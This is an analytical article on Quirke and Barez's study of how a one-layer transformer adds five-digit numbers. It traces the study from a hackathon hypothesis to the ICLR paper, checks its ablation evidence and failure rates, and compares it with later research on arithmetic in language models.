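# Quirke and Barez's study of addition in transformers: hackathon hypothesis, ICLR paper and later revisions

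## The hackathon hypothesis and its path to publication

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, examines how a small neural network adds two whole numbers. It is a work of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out, part by part, what a trained network computes. The study began as a weekend hackathon entry in 2023, in which Quirke, then new to AI research, guessed at the network's method. Quirke and Barez then trained a network of their own, described its algorithm and identified a rare kind of sum that it gets wrong. They presented the paper in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later extended the work to larger models and to subtraction.

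Addition suits this kind of research because anyone can check the answers and the steps of column addition are familiar. The networks are also so small that Quirke and Barez ran each experiment in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

### How a transformer meets a sum

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of units called tokens. In the code that Quirke and Barez (2024) published as *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers*, each digit, plus sign and equals sign is one token. The question 33357+82243= takes 12 tokens, and its answer, 115600, takes six. Every answer has six digits, with a leading zero if necessary, so the first digit is always 0 or 1.

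The model writes its answer from left to right, highest digit first. People add from right to left because carries travel leftwards. For example, 444+555=0999 but 445+555=1000, so raising one units digit by 1 changes every digit of the answer. In the second sum, the units column produces a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns pass it along in a "carry cascade" because the digits in each column add up to 9. The model has to work out the effect of any such cascade before it writes the first digit.

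Inside the model, attention heads move information from one token position to another, for instance from the two hundreds digits of the question to the position where the model predicts an answer digit. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. A one-layer transformer has one set of attention heads followed by one MLP layer. Training adjusts these parts to reduce the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct digit. The loss is about 2.3 for a blind guess among ten digits and close to 0 for a confident correct answer.

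Interpretability researchers call a set of model parts and the connections between them a circuit when they claim that it carries out a particular computation. Two common ways to test such a claim are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers replace a part's output with zero or an average and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, which is more specific, they copy a part's output from the model's run on one question into its run on another. If the part transmits a carry, copying its output from a sum that has the carry into one that lacks it should raise the next answer digit by one.

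### The puzzle and the weekend

Quirke started from an observation by the researchers Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum. They had trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition while studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, learns a rule that works on new ones. When they split the loss into one curve per answer digit, each digit had its own sudden drop. The order of the drops changed between training runs, although answer tokens 0 and 1 tended to come first. Fifteen-digit addition had 16 drops. Nanda and Lieberum took the separate drops as a sign of separate circuits, but Quirke and Barez note that nobody had looked for the circuits themselves.

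Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, runs weekend hackathons called Alignment Jams. According to *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, the announcement of an earlier event, teams began on Friday evening and submitted by Sunday afternoon, and participants in the previous round had worked 17 hours on average. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, the invitation to the April 2023 event, lists Nanda as keynote speaker and provider of starter material for the third time. A newcomer looking for a small open problem would therefore probably have come across his work quickly.

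### Five tasks and a jigsaw

At Alignment Jam #10, later in 2023, Quirke (2023) submitted *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*. The idea was to break column addition into the smallest possible tasks and suppose that the network learns each of them separately. Three "base" tasks look only at the two digits in one column:

- Base add: the sum of the two digits modulo 10, ignoring carries, so that 7 and 9 give 6.
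- Make carry (ForceCarry in the submission): whether the two digits alone sum to 10 or more.
- Sum to nine (Sum9): whether they sum to exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry that comes in.

Two "compound" tasks connect the columns. UseForceCarry adds 1 to a column when the column to its right produces a carry. UseSum9 handles the case where the column to the right sums to 9 and has itself received a carry, as in Quirke's example 00550+00450=01000, where the carry from the tens passes through the hundreds column, which sums to 9.

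Quirke based this scheme on a jigsaw analogy. Sixty people stand around a table, each holding one piece of a sixty-piece jigsaw. They do not talk and have not seen the picture, and each may place their piece only when certain where it goes. The four people with corner pieces go first, then the eight with edge pieces next to the corners, and so on towards the middle. An order appears without anyone planning it, because most pieces can be placed only after others. Quirke proposed that neurons in training behave like these people, with epochs of training as the time slices.

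The analogy fits Base add well enough, since Base add improves the answers whatever else the network has learned. It fits Make carry less well. Quirke called Make carry an "enabler" task that brings no improvement until UseForceCarry exists. But training strengthens whatever reduces the loss, and a carry detector does not reduce it until something uses its output. The detector and the part that uses it therefore more plausibly develop together, whereas a person can place a corner piece on its own. So there is a reason to expect Base add before the use of carries, but little reason to expect a separate stage in which the network first discovers Make carry and Sum to nine.

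### Where 50, 45 and 5 come from

Quirke predicted that Base add alone would get a single answer digit right 50% of the time, that UseForceCarry would add 45 percentage points, and that UseSum9 would add the last 5. The units digit was the exception because it never receives a carry, so Base add alone always gets it right.

These figures follow from counting. There are 100 possible pairs of digits in a column. If the upper digit is 0, no lower digit makes a carry; if it is 1, only 9 does; if it is 2, 8 and 9 do. The total is 0+1+2+...+9 = 45 pairs that make a carry. Ten pairs sum to 9, and the other 45 sum to 8 or less. Write c₁ for the probability of a carry out of the units column, c₂ for the tens, and so on. Then c₁ = 0.45, and for each higher column

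cₙ₊₁ = 0.45 + 0.10 × cₙ

because a column sends out a carry either when its own digits make one or when they sum to 9 and a carry arrives from below. The sequence runs 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and closes in on one half. Base add is right whenever no carry comes in, which gives the following accuracies for random questions.

| Answer digit | Base add alone | Added by UseForceCarry | Added by UseSum9 |
|---|---|---|---|
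| Units | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 55% | 45 points | 0 |
| Hundreds | 50.5% | 45 points | 4.5 points |
| Thousands | 50.05% | 45 points | 4.95 points |
| Ten-thousands | 50.005% | 45 points | 4.995 points |

Quirke's round numbers are therefore right for the three higher columns and slightly wrong for the tens, where Base add reaches 55% and UseSum9 adds nothing because the units column never receives a carry to pass on. Most of the 5 points in the table's last column come from carries that pass through a single column summing to 9. Carries that pass through two or more such columns account for less than half a percentage point of any digit's accuracy, so a model can fail on all of them and still score very well on random sums. The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez trained is weak on exactly these carries.

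The hackathon entry gave its figures as gains in accuracy, but Quirke and Barez mistakenly carried the 50% and the 5% into the paper as reductions in loss. For one of the higher digits, a model that always gives the best probabilities it can has a loss of 2.30 when guessing blindly. With Base add alone, it must give equal probability to two neighbouring digits, for a loss of 0.69. Using Make carry from the column below as well reduces the loss to about 0.17, and UseSum9 removes the rest. The first step therefore accounts for 70% of the total fall in loss and the last for about 7%. The order of importance stays the same, but a loss curve should not fall in the proportions 50, 45 and 5.

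Quirke also claimed, while acknowledging that he had not proved it, that any other way of dividing up addition would be equivalent to these tasks. This is reasonable as a claim about information, because any correct method's answers must depend on carries and on columns that sum to 9. It is much riskier as a claim about mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a transformer that did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, used trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Nobody would have arrived at that method by thinking about how people add. Finding out whether the five tasks correspond to parts of the network therefore required examining its internals.

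The submission lists experiments that Quirke proposed but did not run that weekend, for lack of time and of knowledge of neural network analysis and TransformerLens, the software for it. One proposal was to feed the model sums in which every column makes a carry, such as 33333+88888, and note which neurons respond most strongly. Sums with a carry in a single column, such as 22222+44944, would then narrow the search to one digit. Finally, Quirke would set those neurons to zero and check whether the carry disappeared. The first step is weak evidence by itself, because a neuron that responds to 33333+88888 might be responding to the digit 8. The last step, an ablation, could have produced evidence against the hypothesis. For Sum to nine alone, Quirke proposed only the search for active neurons.

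### The sixteen drops

The submission argued, without experiments, that the five tasks account for what Nanda and Lieberum saw. Its boldest claim is an explanation of the 16 drops in fifteen-digit addition. Quirke attributes one visible drop to Base add, which improves all digits at roughly the same time. He attributes the other 15 to UseForceCarry, which improves the digits at different times because each column depends on the one below it. In his account, the gains from UseSum9 are too small to see.

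But a fifteen-digit sum has a sixteen-digit answer, and Nanda and Lieberum had found a drop for each answer digit. This simpler explanation and Quirke's both predict n+1 drops for n-digit sums, six for five digits and 16 for fifteen, so the total can't show which is right. If Quirke's count is right, the curves for most digits should drop twice, and the first drop should come at about the same time for all of them. The observed drops were separate for each digit, as the simpler explanation predicts.

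The waiting is also hard to justify. The carry that UseForceCarry brings into the thousands depends only on the two hundreds digits in the question, so the model does not have to get the hundreds right first. Only UseSum9 makes columns depend on each other in a chain, and Quirke had set its effects aside as invisible. A chain would in any case impose a fixed order from the units upwards, but the actual order varied between runs. The figure of 15 is also doubtful, because the units digit receives no carry, which leaves 14 columns. The count reaches 15 only if it includes the leading 0 or 1, which has no column of its own in Quirke's scheme.

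Quirke's reading of the early drops has a similar problem. Quirke took token 0 to be the units digit, which needs only Base add, and token 1 to be the tens. But the model writes the highest digit first. If Nanda and Lieberum numbered the tokens in the order of writing, token 0 is the leading digit, which may be quick to learn simply because it has two possible values. These problems don't refute the five tasks, but they mean that the hypothesis had almost no evidence at the end of the weekend beyond the arithmetic of carries.

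### From the hackathon to ICLR

The next stage was the Apart Lab fellowship. In an appeal for funds for the first half of 2024, Apart Research described it as an online programme of three to six months in which fellows ran their own projects and became first authors, while Apart supplied mentors and project management. In 2023 Apart had 24 fellows and held 17 hackathons, which produced more than 170 projects. There was then no stage between the hackathons and the fellowship; Apart introduced its shorter "Studio" programme in late 2024. The study's subject, mechanistic interpretability, was also close to Apart's interests. Answering questions about its 2025 fundraising, Apart's leadership said that most of its earliest papers were in this field because its research director at the time worked on it.

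Quirke was the sole author of the hackathon entry and the first author of the paper. Barez, the second author, was affiliated with Apart and Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. In their acknowledgements, Quirke and Barez thank Apart Lab, along with Esben Kran and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who led Apart, and Clement Neo, who became a co-author of the follow-up. They posted the preprint in October 2023, a few months after the hackathon. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster for its 2024 meeting in Vienna, and the final text is in the conference proceedings (Quirke and Barez, 2024). Quirke and Barez kept the jigsaw as an appendix, with circuits in place of neurons. A trained model, loss curves sorted by task, and ablations were missing from the hackathon entry and were added during the fellowship months.

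In a late 2025 funding appeal, Apart Research reports that Quirke calls the experience a "transformation", from an IT professional with no AI experience to research project manager at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and research lead at the company Martian, with five papers and $90,000 in grants. Apart had a fundraising reason to publish this account. Its leadership wrote in the 2025 reply that it had been surprised by how much anecdotes matter to funders and had put personal stories throughout the campaign, and Apart Research's appeal from the same year directs donors to a page of testimonials.

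Other sources support parts of the story. FAR.AI's profile, *Philip Quirke*, confirms the job there and describes an earlier career as an Agile coach, software architect and business analyst who managed teams of up to 30 people. ML Anthology's *Quirke, Philip*, a bibliographic index entry, lists two publications, the ICLR paper and a 2025 position paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference; the figure of five may include preprints and workshop papers. No testimonial can establish whether Quirke would have made the move without Apart. The hackathon entry is better evidence of the starting point, because Quirke had no career change to promote yet and gave inexperience as a reason for having run no experiments.

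## What the one-layer model was shown to do

For the paper, Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. A training run used about 1.5 million of the 10 billion possible sums (100,000 × 100,000), or 0.015%, in fresh batches of 64, so the model had to learn a method that works on sums outside its training data. The training data included extra sums in which a carry passes through several columns summing to 9, because such sums are rare.

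The finding that each head does one task depends partly on the model having three heads. Models with two or four heads also learned to add, but their heads divided the tasks less cleanly. With two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits at once, which suggests that it did several tasks. With four, two of the heads attended to exactly the same digits and seemed to share one task. Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that model was the easiest to understand.

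### Where the heads look

An attention pattern records how strongly each head, at each token position, draws on the earlier tokens. In this model, each of the three heads draws on the two question digits in a different column. At the next position, all three move one column to the right. Plotted on a grid, the pattern forms two descending staircases, one for each number in the question, with steps three blocks wide. The same "double staircase" appears in models trained on 10-digit and 15-digit sums.

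The model works out each answer digit afresh, and its heads do not use the digits it has already written. A person who has written the 1 at the start of 1000 knows that a carry reached the top column and can use that fact for the next digit. Because the model does not do this, its answers can be inconsistent, with one digit reflecting a carry that is missing from the digit to its left.

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it passes on. For that, Quirke and Barez relied on ablation.

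### Ablation by position

A question and its answer take up 18 token positions, numbered 0 to 17. Quirke and Barez set the layer's output to zero at one position at a time and treated a loss above 0.08 as a sign that the position mattered. By this test, only six positions matter, from the equals sign at position 11 through position 16, with losses ranging from 0.322 to 1.181. The loss was 0.070 for each of the other 12 positions.

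They then repeated the experiment on 100 hand-made questions and 64 random ones and noted which answer digits were wrong. Ablating a position mostly damaged one digit, the one the model writes next. For example, ablating position 12 caused errors in only the ten-thousands digit in 97 questions, while the next most common pattern of errors occurred seven times. An early abstract of the paper reports that the model "starts calculations late but executes them rapidly".

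But a one-layer transformer would give this result whatever method of addition it had learned. Information moves between positions only once, when the heads read the tokens, so nothing that the model computes at position 5 can reach position 12. The layer's output at a position affects only the prediction of the next token. Positions 0 to 10 come too early to predict any answer digit, and position 17 holds the last digit, after which there is nothing to predict. The stray errors in other digits presumably come from sums that the intact model also gets wrong.

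### Ablation by head

Removing single heads is a better test, because the architecture does not determine the result. On questions without carries, Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. The loss was 0.016 without head 0, 0.062 without head 2 and 4.712 without head 1. A loss of 4.712 is about twice that of a blind guess, so without head 1 the model gave high probability to wrong answers. This is good evidence that head 1 supplies Base add.

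These numbers come from the appendix. The main text gives a loss of 3.7 and a different head number. Heads have no natural order, and a different head can learn the same job in a new training run, so the two sets of numbers probably come from different runs. The discrepancy matters little to the claim, because both losses are far higher than the loss from blind guessing.

Questions without carries can't show what the other two heads do. The most useful evidence about those heads comes from a second one-layer model that Quirke and Barez added in a later version of the paper. They trained it with a different random seed and optimiser, and it had to write a plus sign before its answer. They ablated each head at each position and recorded which answer digits became less accurate.

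| Head | Answer digits that depend on it | Matching job in the claimed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | All six | Base add in the digit's own column |
| Head 0 | All except the units | Make carry or Sum to nine, one column lower |
| Head 2 | All except the units and tens | Make carry, two columns lower |

The gaps are where the algorithm predicts them. The units digit has no lower column, the tens digit has one, and the hundreds digit is the lowest with two. Quirke and Barez report that the first model behaves the same way. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but it shows only that a digit needs a head, not what the head transmits. Activation patching could have tested what it transmits.

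### The algorithm step by step

According to Quirke and Barez, the model combines three signals for each answer digit:

- One head supplies Base add for the digit's own column, which has ten possible values.
- One head reports on the next column down. Its two digits either make a carry, sum to exactly 9, or do neither, which gives three possible values.
- One head reports whether the column below that makes a carry, which gives two possible values.

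The MLP layer then turns the signals into a digit. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of signals, and the paper proposes that the layer has memorised the right digit for each, though Quirke and Barez say they have not proved this. The third signal matters only when the next column down sums to 9, so the 60 combinations reduce to 20 cases: ten base digits, each with or without an incoming carry. The layer might instead determine whether there is a carry and then add it. Ablating the layer can't distinguish between these two mechanisms, because the model would answer wrongly either way.

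Quirke and Barez also did not work out how the model produces the first digits of the answer. The leading digit has no column of input digits to add, so no head can supply Base add for it, yet all three heads matter there. The published pseudocode, a plain-language program for the algorithm, handles the leading digit only if both numbers start with an extra zero.

With that zero in place, the pseudocode correctly gives 100 for 045+055. The hundreds column has a base digit of 0, and the program adds 1 because the tens column sums to 9 and the units column makes a carry. The tens digit is 0 because 9 plus the carry is 10, and the units digit is 0 because 5+5 is also 10.

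In 0445+0555 the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9, and the program fails:

| Answer digit | Base add | One column lower | Two columns lower | Program writes | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | Sums to 9 | No carry of its own | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | Sums to 9 | Makes a carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Makes a carry | None | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 0 | None | None | 0 | 0 |

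The program answers 0000 instead of 1000. For the thousands digit, it checks only the hundreds and tens, finds no carry in either, and so misses the carry that starts in the units. The paper identifies this rare kind of sum as a weakness of the model.

### How often it should fail

The pseudocode fails when a column makes a carry and the next two columns above it both sum to 9. In a five-digit sum, that carry can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds. Each case has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045 in uniformly random sums. No two of them can occur together, because some column would have to make a carry and sum to 9 at the same time. The total is therefore

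3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0135,

or 13,500 failures per million.

In the follow-up study, later titled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer, three-head model to reproduce the earlier results. It got 12,621 of a million test questions wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12,400 to 12,800. They also counted 15 useful attention heads, counting a head once for each position where it matters, and six useful MLP layers on the same basis. Head ablations in the second ICLR model also give a total of 15, with six positions for head 1, five for head 0 and four for head 2. The two models may be the same, so this isn't necessarily a separate confirmation.

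The comparison depends on how the test questions were drawn, which Quirke and colleagues do not say. They altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases. For addition, they changed random digits so that some columns sum to 9. If the test set had the same mixture and each column had a 50% chance of being changed, the pseudocode would fail on about 13% of questions. The measured failure rate is about a tenth of that, so the test sums were most likely random, or close to it.

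On that assumption the agreement is good but not exact, because 13,500 lies outside the interval. The leading digit may account for the difference. A carry that starts in the hundreds and passes through the top two columns causes an error only in the leading digit. If the three heads attended to the top three columns when the model predicts that digit, the model would have enough information to get such sums right. A model that always got them right would fail on 9,000 sums per million, and the measured figure lies between 9,000 and 13,500.

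Quirke and colleagues also list changes that did not reduce the loss. Adding still more hard examples only sped up training, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause. Giving the one-layer model four or five heads did not help either, which is a little surprising because a fourth head could in principle attend to a column three places down. The extra head may have been redundant, as in the ICLR paper's four-head model, where two heads attended to the same digits and so the fourth head did not give the model access to more of them. The researchers also replaced the equals sign with the word "equals" to give the model more steps before it had to answer. Extra steps are of little use in a one-layer model because later positions can't read what the model computed at earlier ones. A second layer removes that restriction, and two layers with three heads was the smallest design that reduced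 the loss substantially.

### The conflict over 555 + 446

The follow-up by Quirke and colleagues describes the older model differently from the ICLR paper. It says the model uses only Base add and Make carry, and predicts 0901 for 555+446, where the correct answer is 1001. The ICLR pseudocode gives 0001, since it carries correctly into the hundreds and misses only the leading digit. A program with only Base add and Make carry does give 0901, because it cannot pass a carry through even one column that sums to 9.

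Such a program would also be wrong far more often. It fails whenever a column makes a carry and the next column up sums to 9. This can happen in four places in a five-digit sum, each with a probability of 0.045, and three pairs of these places can fail in the same sum. The failure rate is therefore 4 × 0.045 − 3 × 0.045² = 0.174.

| | Answer to 555+446 | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Base add and Make carry only | 0901 | 173,925 (calculated) |
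| ICLR pseudocode | 0001 | 13,500 (calculated) |
| One-layer model in the follow-up | 0901 (stated in the text) | 12,621 (measured) |

The follow-up's measurement therefore contradicts its description of the model. Extra hard cases in the test questions would make the contradiction worse, because a model with only Base add and Make carry would fail even more often. The ICLR account, in which the model also uses Sum to nine, fits the measurement much better.

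The answer 0901 most likely came from the simplified description, not from a run of the model. Not all the worked examples in the follow-up are reliable. One gives 44450+5550 as 10000, when the answer is 50000. Running the model on 555+446 would show what it writes for that sum. A sum such as 45+55, in which the carry passes through a single column summing to 9, would be more informative, because the pseudocode gets it right and the simpler program answers 000.

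### The loss figures

The training losses support the algorithm less well than the ablations do. The final loss was 0.009 for five-digit addition, 0.011 for ten digits and 0.031 for fifteen. Each answer digit had its own loss curve, as Nanda and Lieberum had seen. Quirke and Barez also split the curve for the thousands digit by task. In the second phase of training, the model's improvement on carries lagged behind its improvement on Base add, while the loss on cascades remained high and erratic. They take the lag as support for the model calculating the tasks separately, but a single mechanism would also produce a lag if carries were harder to learn.

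The final losses for each digit, given in the appendix, are the opposite of what the algorithm implies. If the algorithm is right, the tens digit should be easy because it depends on only two columns, and the errors should fall on the three highest digits, where a carry can arrive through two columns that each sum to 9. Instead, the tens digit has the highest loss, 0.046, followed by the hundreds at 0.008 and the thousands at 0.003. The losses for the two highest digits are both below 0.001.

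The losses by question type are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The loss is 0.021 on questions that need only Base add, 0.001 on those that also need a carry, and less than 0.001 on those that need Sum to nine, which include the cascades. The model thus appears to do best on the hardest questions. Quirke and Barez caution that the three types make up 61%, 33% and 6% of the questions, so the losses at this level are "not very informative".

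Sample size may be the reason. The tables report the loss at the end of training. If that is the loss on the last batch of 64 questions, the percentages would correspond to 39, 21 and 4 questions. Even in a batch of 64 purely random sums, there is a 42% chance that the pseudocode fails on none of them, so a very low loss could simply mean that the last batch had no difficult carries. A large fixed test set, with separate scores for carries through one, two and three columns summing to 9, would have given much clearer evidence.

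### Changes between versions

The preprint went through nine versions, and the wording of its claims became more cautious. In the earlier abstract, Quirke and Barez write "We reveal that the model divides the task into parallel, digit-specific streams". In the later one, they introduce the same point with "Our findings suggests" and leave out the remark about the model starting late and working rapidly. Both abstracts describe the findings as validated by "rigorous testing and mathematical modeling", a description that fits the findings about the heads' roles better than those about the MLP lookup.

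The main new evidence was a second model, trained with a different seed and optimiser. It made it less likely that the algorithm was an accident of one run, although two models are a small sample and both had three heads. An automated search of the second model looked for nodes (a head or MLP layer at one token position) that perform the algorithm's tasks. It found nodes for Base add, Make carry and the use of Sum to nine, but could not identify the purpose of some other nodes, which are marked with question marks on the resulting map.

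## Comparable studies by other researchers

Between 2024 and 2026, several other groups studied how transformers add numbers. None reran Quirke and Barez's experiments or tested their one-layer algorithm, so results that agree with theirs are parallel findings, not replications.

### Small models with two layers

In the closest parallel, *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024), Kruthoff trained small transformers on three-digit sums with answers below 1000. Most were encoder-only models, which produce all the answer digits at once. All six of the main two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. According to Kruthoff, the first layer adds the two digits in each column. In the second layer, attention heads determine which columns need a carry, and the MLP then adds it.

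The best evidence for this division of labour is an ablation of the final MLP layer. Without it, the models still got 90–96% of the digits right in sums without carries, but at most 14% of the digits that needed a carry. Nearly all the wrong digits in the second group were exactly 1 too low. Quirke and Barez could not tell whether the MLP layer in their model looks up each digit or adds a carry. The final MLP layer in Kruthoff's models adds a carry, but the only MLP layer in a one-layer model must do more and may work differently.

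After the first layer, the models' internal activity falls into groups by whether a column sums to 10 or more, with sums of exactly 9 in a separate group. Quirke and colleagues propose a similar three-way split for the larger models in their follow-up: a column's own digits give a carry of 1, a carry of 0 or, when they sum to exactly 9, an uncertain carry that depends on the columns below. The grouping is weaker evidence than the ablation, because a model can hold information it does not use.

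Keeping answers below 1000 also limits the test, because a carry can then pass through at most one column that sums to 9. Kruthoff trained another two-layer model on four-digit sums, where a carry can pass through two such columns, and it also reached perfect accuracy.

The one-layer models did worse. They developed the same staircase attention pattern as Quirke and Barez's model but never reached perfect accuracy, and their internal activity did not separate the sums that need a carry from those that don't. Kruthoff concluded that they do not implement the carrying algorithm. A likely reason is that they had two attention heads, while the ICLR pseudocode needs three signals. Long cascades can't explain the failures, because the pseudocode would get all of Kruthoff's three-digit sums right.

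### Whether one layer is enough

In the follow-up by Quirke and colleagues, a second layer reduced the errors, but extra heads did not. Results from a 2026 contest called AdderBoard suggest that one layer can still handle long cascades. The contest's organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had one layer, one attention head and 62 parameters. The smallest entry with weights set by hand had one layer and 10 parameters, and both entries scored 100%.

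The pass mark is lower, at 99% of 10,000 random sums, and a model can reach it while failing on every long cascade. A carry that passes through at least three columns summing to 9 can start in any of the seven lowest columns, so it occurs in about

7 × 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.00315

of random ten-digit sums. A model that failed on all of these would still score 99.7%. The ICLR pseudocode, which already fails at two such columns, would score about 96.4% and miss the mark. A score of 100% is more informative, but not about the longest cascades. Ten thousand random sums should include about 30 in which a carry passes through three or more columns summing to 9, about three with four or more, and usually none with five or more. Only ten additional edge cases test those.

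The contest also allows entrants to reverse the digits, which makes the task much easier. If the model writes the lowest digit first, it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. That column produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two question digits. In 445+555, the units sum to 10 and the answer digit is 0, so there is a carry. The tens sum to 9 and the answer digit is again 0, so there is another carry. The model never has to look back more than one column, however long the cascade. The leaderboard gives the digit order for only one entry, so the scores alone don't establish that one layer can do Quirke and Barez's version of the task.

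However, a one-layer model can in principle add numbers of a fixed length with the highest digit first. A column receives a carry exactly when the parts of the two numbers to its right add up to at least 10 for one column, 100 for two, 1000 for three and so on. An attention head computes a weighted average of what it reads, so it could weight each column ten times as heavily as the column to its right and measure the whole total in one step. For example, 445+555 reaches the threshold of 1000, while 444+555 falls one short. This method needs high precision, because with five columns the model has to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000. One of the one-layer entries on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard, with 33 hand-set parameters, gets its carry from such a running total and uses double-precision arithmetic. The failures of the trained one-layer models therefore more likely reflect what training tends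 to find than a limit of the architecture.

### Short lookahead in large language models

Some large language models have trouble with the same sums, even though they learn addition from ordinary text. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3 on sums of three-digit numbers. They propose that a model predicting one digit checks only the next column to the right for a carry, and guesses if that column sums to 9.

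The errors occur mostly where this proposal predicts. Mistral got 99–100% of sums right when the tens column alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds. It got 77% right when the tens digits summed to 9 and the units produced a carry, and 71% when the tens digits summed to 9 and the units produced no carry.

But these figures are also evidence against pure guessing. A model that ignored the units could not distinguish the two hard cases, so its success rates on them could add up to no more than about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%, so both models must use some information about the units to predict the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their heuristic would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Weighting the sums by how often they occur lowers the figure to 95%,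 because 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs. Gemma-2-9B's overall score of 98.8% is higher than either figure.

The ICLR pseudocode checks two columns, so it would get all of these three-digit sums right. The language models seem to fall between that algorithm and a strict one-column lookahead, because they use the second column unreliably.

Baeumel and colleagues also ran an activation-patching experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a kind of test that the one-layer study lacked. They took neurons associated with the tens digit and copied their activity from a sum such as 347+482, where the tens produce a carry, into one such as 347+231, where they don't. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the model has a separate signal for a carry from the next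 column, as Quirke and Barez propose for their own model.

### Rotation instead of columns

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add two numbers by combining their rotations, like moving the hand of a clock, rather than working column by column.

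Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J with activation patching, but patched in the fitted helix instead of the model's own representation of a number. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original representation. The helix therefore captures most, but not all, of what the model uses.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced similar circles to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6+8=14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These are about 0.2% of the neurons in one MLP layer, but removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. When the researchers copied the model's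 internal result from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

According to Anthropic's 2025 analysis of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model adds by combining lookup tables for pairs of digits with rough estimates of the size of the sum. The analysis identified features that track the units and tens digits of the answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the same two digits, and others that track properties such as whether the sum is odd or even.

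These accounts agree on one of the original five tasks, Base add, which in the units column gives the same information as a circle with a period of 10. They differ on how the model computes this information and on whether there is a separate carry.

| Study | Models | How numbers enter the model | Treatment of carries | Cites Quirke and Barez? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruthoff | Mainly small two-layer models | One token per digit | Separate step in the second layer | No |
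| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral, Gemma-2, Llama-3 | One token per digit, or per three digits in Llama-3 | Signal from the next column | Yes |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-3.1 | One token per number | No separate step described | Not in its review of earlier work |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1 | One token per number | No separate step described | Yes, with the follow-up |

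Tokenization may explain much of the difference. A model must pass carries between answer tokens if it writes digit by digit, but not if it produces the whole answer as one token. Llama-3 writes six-digit sums as two three-digit tokens, and Baeumel and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped sharply at the end of the first token when a carry had to pass through the top column of the second. The model might use rotation within a token and a short lookahead between tokens, though nobody has tested the two accounts together. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue more generally that language models produce their outputs through several parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. If so, finding one mechanism for addition does not rule out another in the same model.

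### How much a circuit explains

Much of this evidence shows that a model needs certain parts to do addition. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined how much can be concluded from such evidence. They used two automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, in five language models.

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across questions. With one method, a median of 88.6% of a single question's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the questions for that task. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing a different task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task, but their median overlap between questions was only 3.9%.

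The choice of method also affected the resulting circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

Quirke and Barez's models only add, so removing a head can't damage their performance on other tasks. The comparable test is whether removing a head harms only the digits that depend on it according to the algorithm, and their second one-layer model passes. Li and Subramani's results are a bigger problem for extending this approach to large models, where a head that is necessary for addition may be necessary for almost everything.

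### A proposal for continuous review

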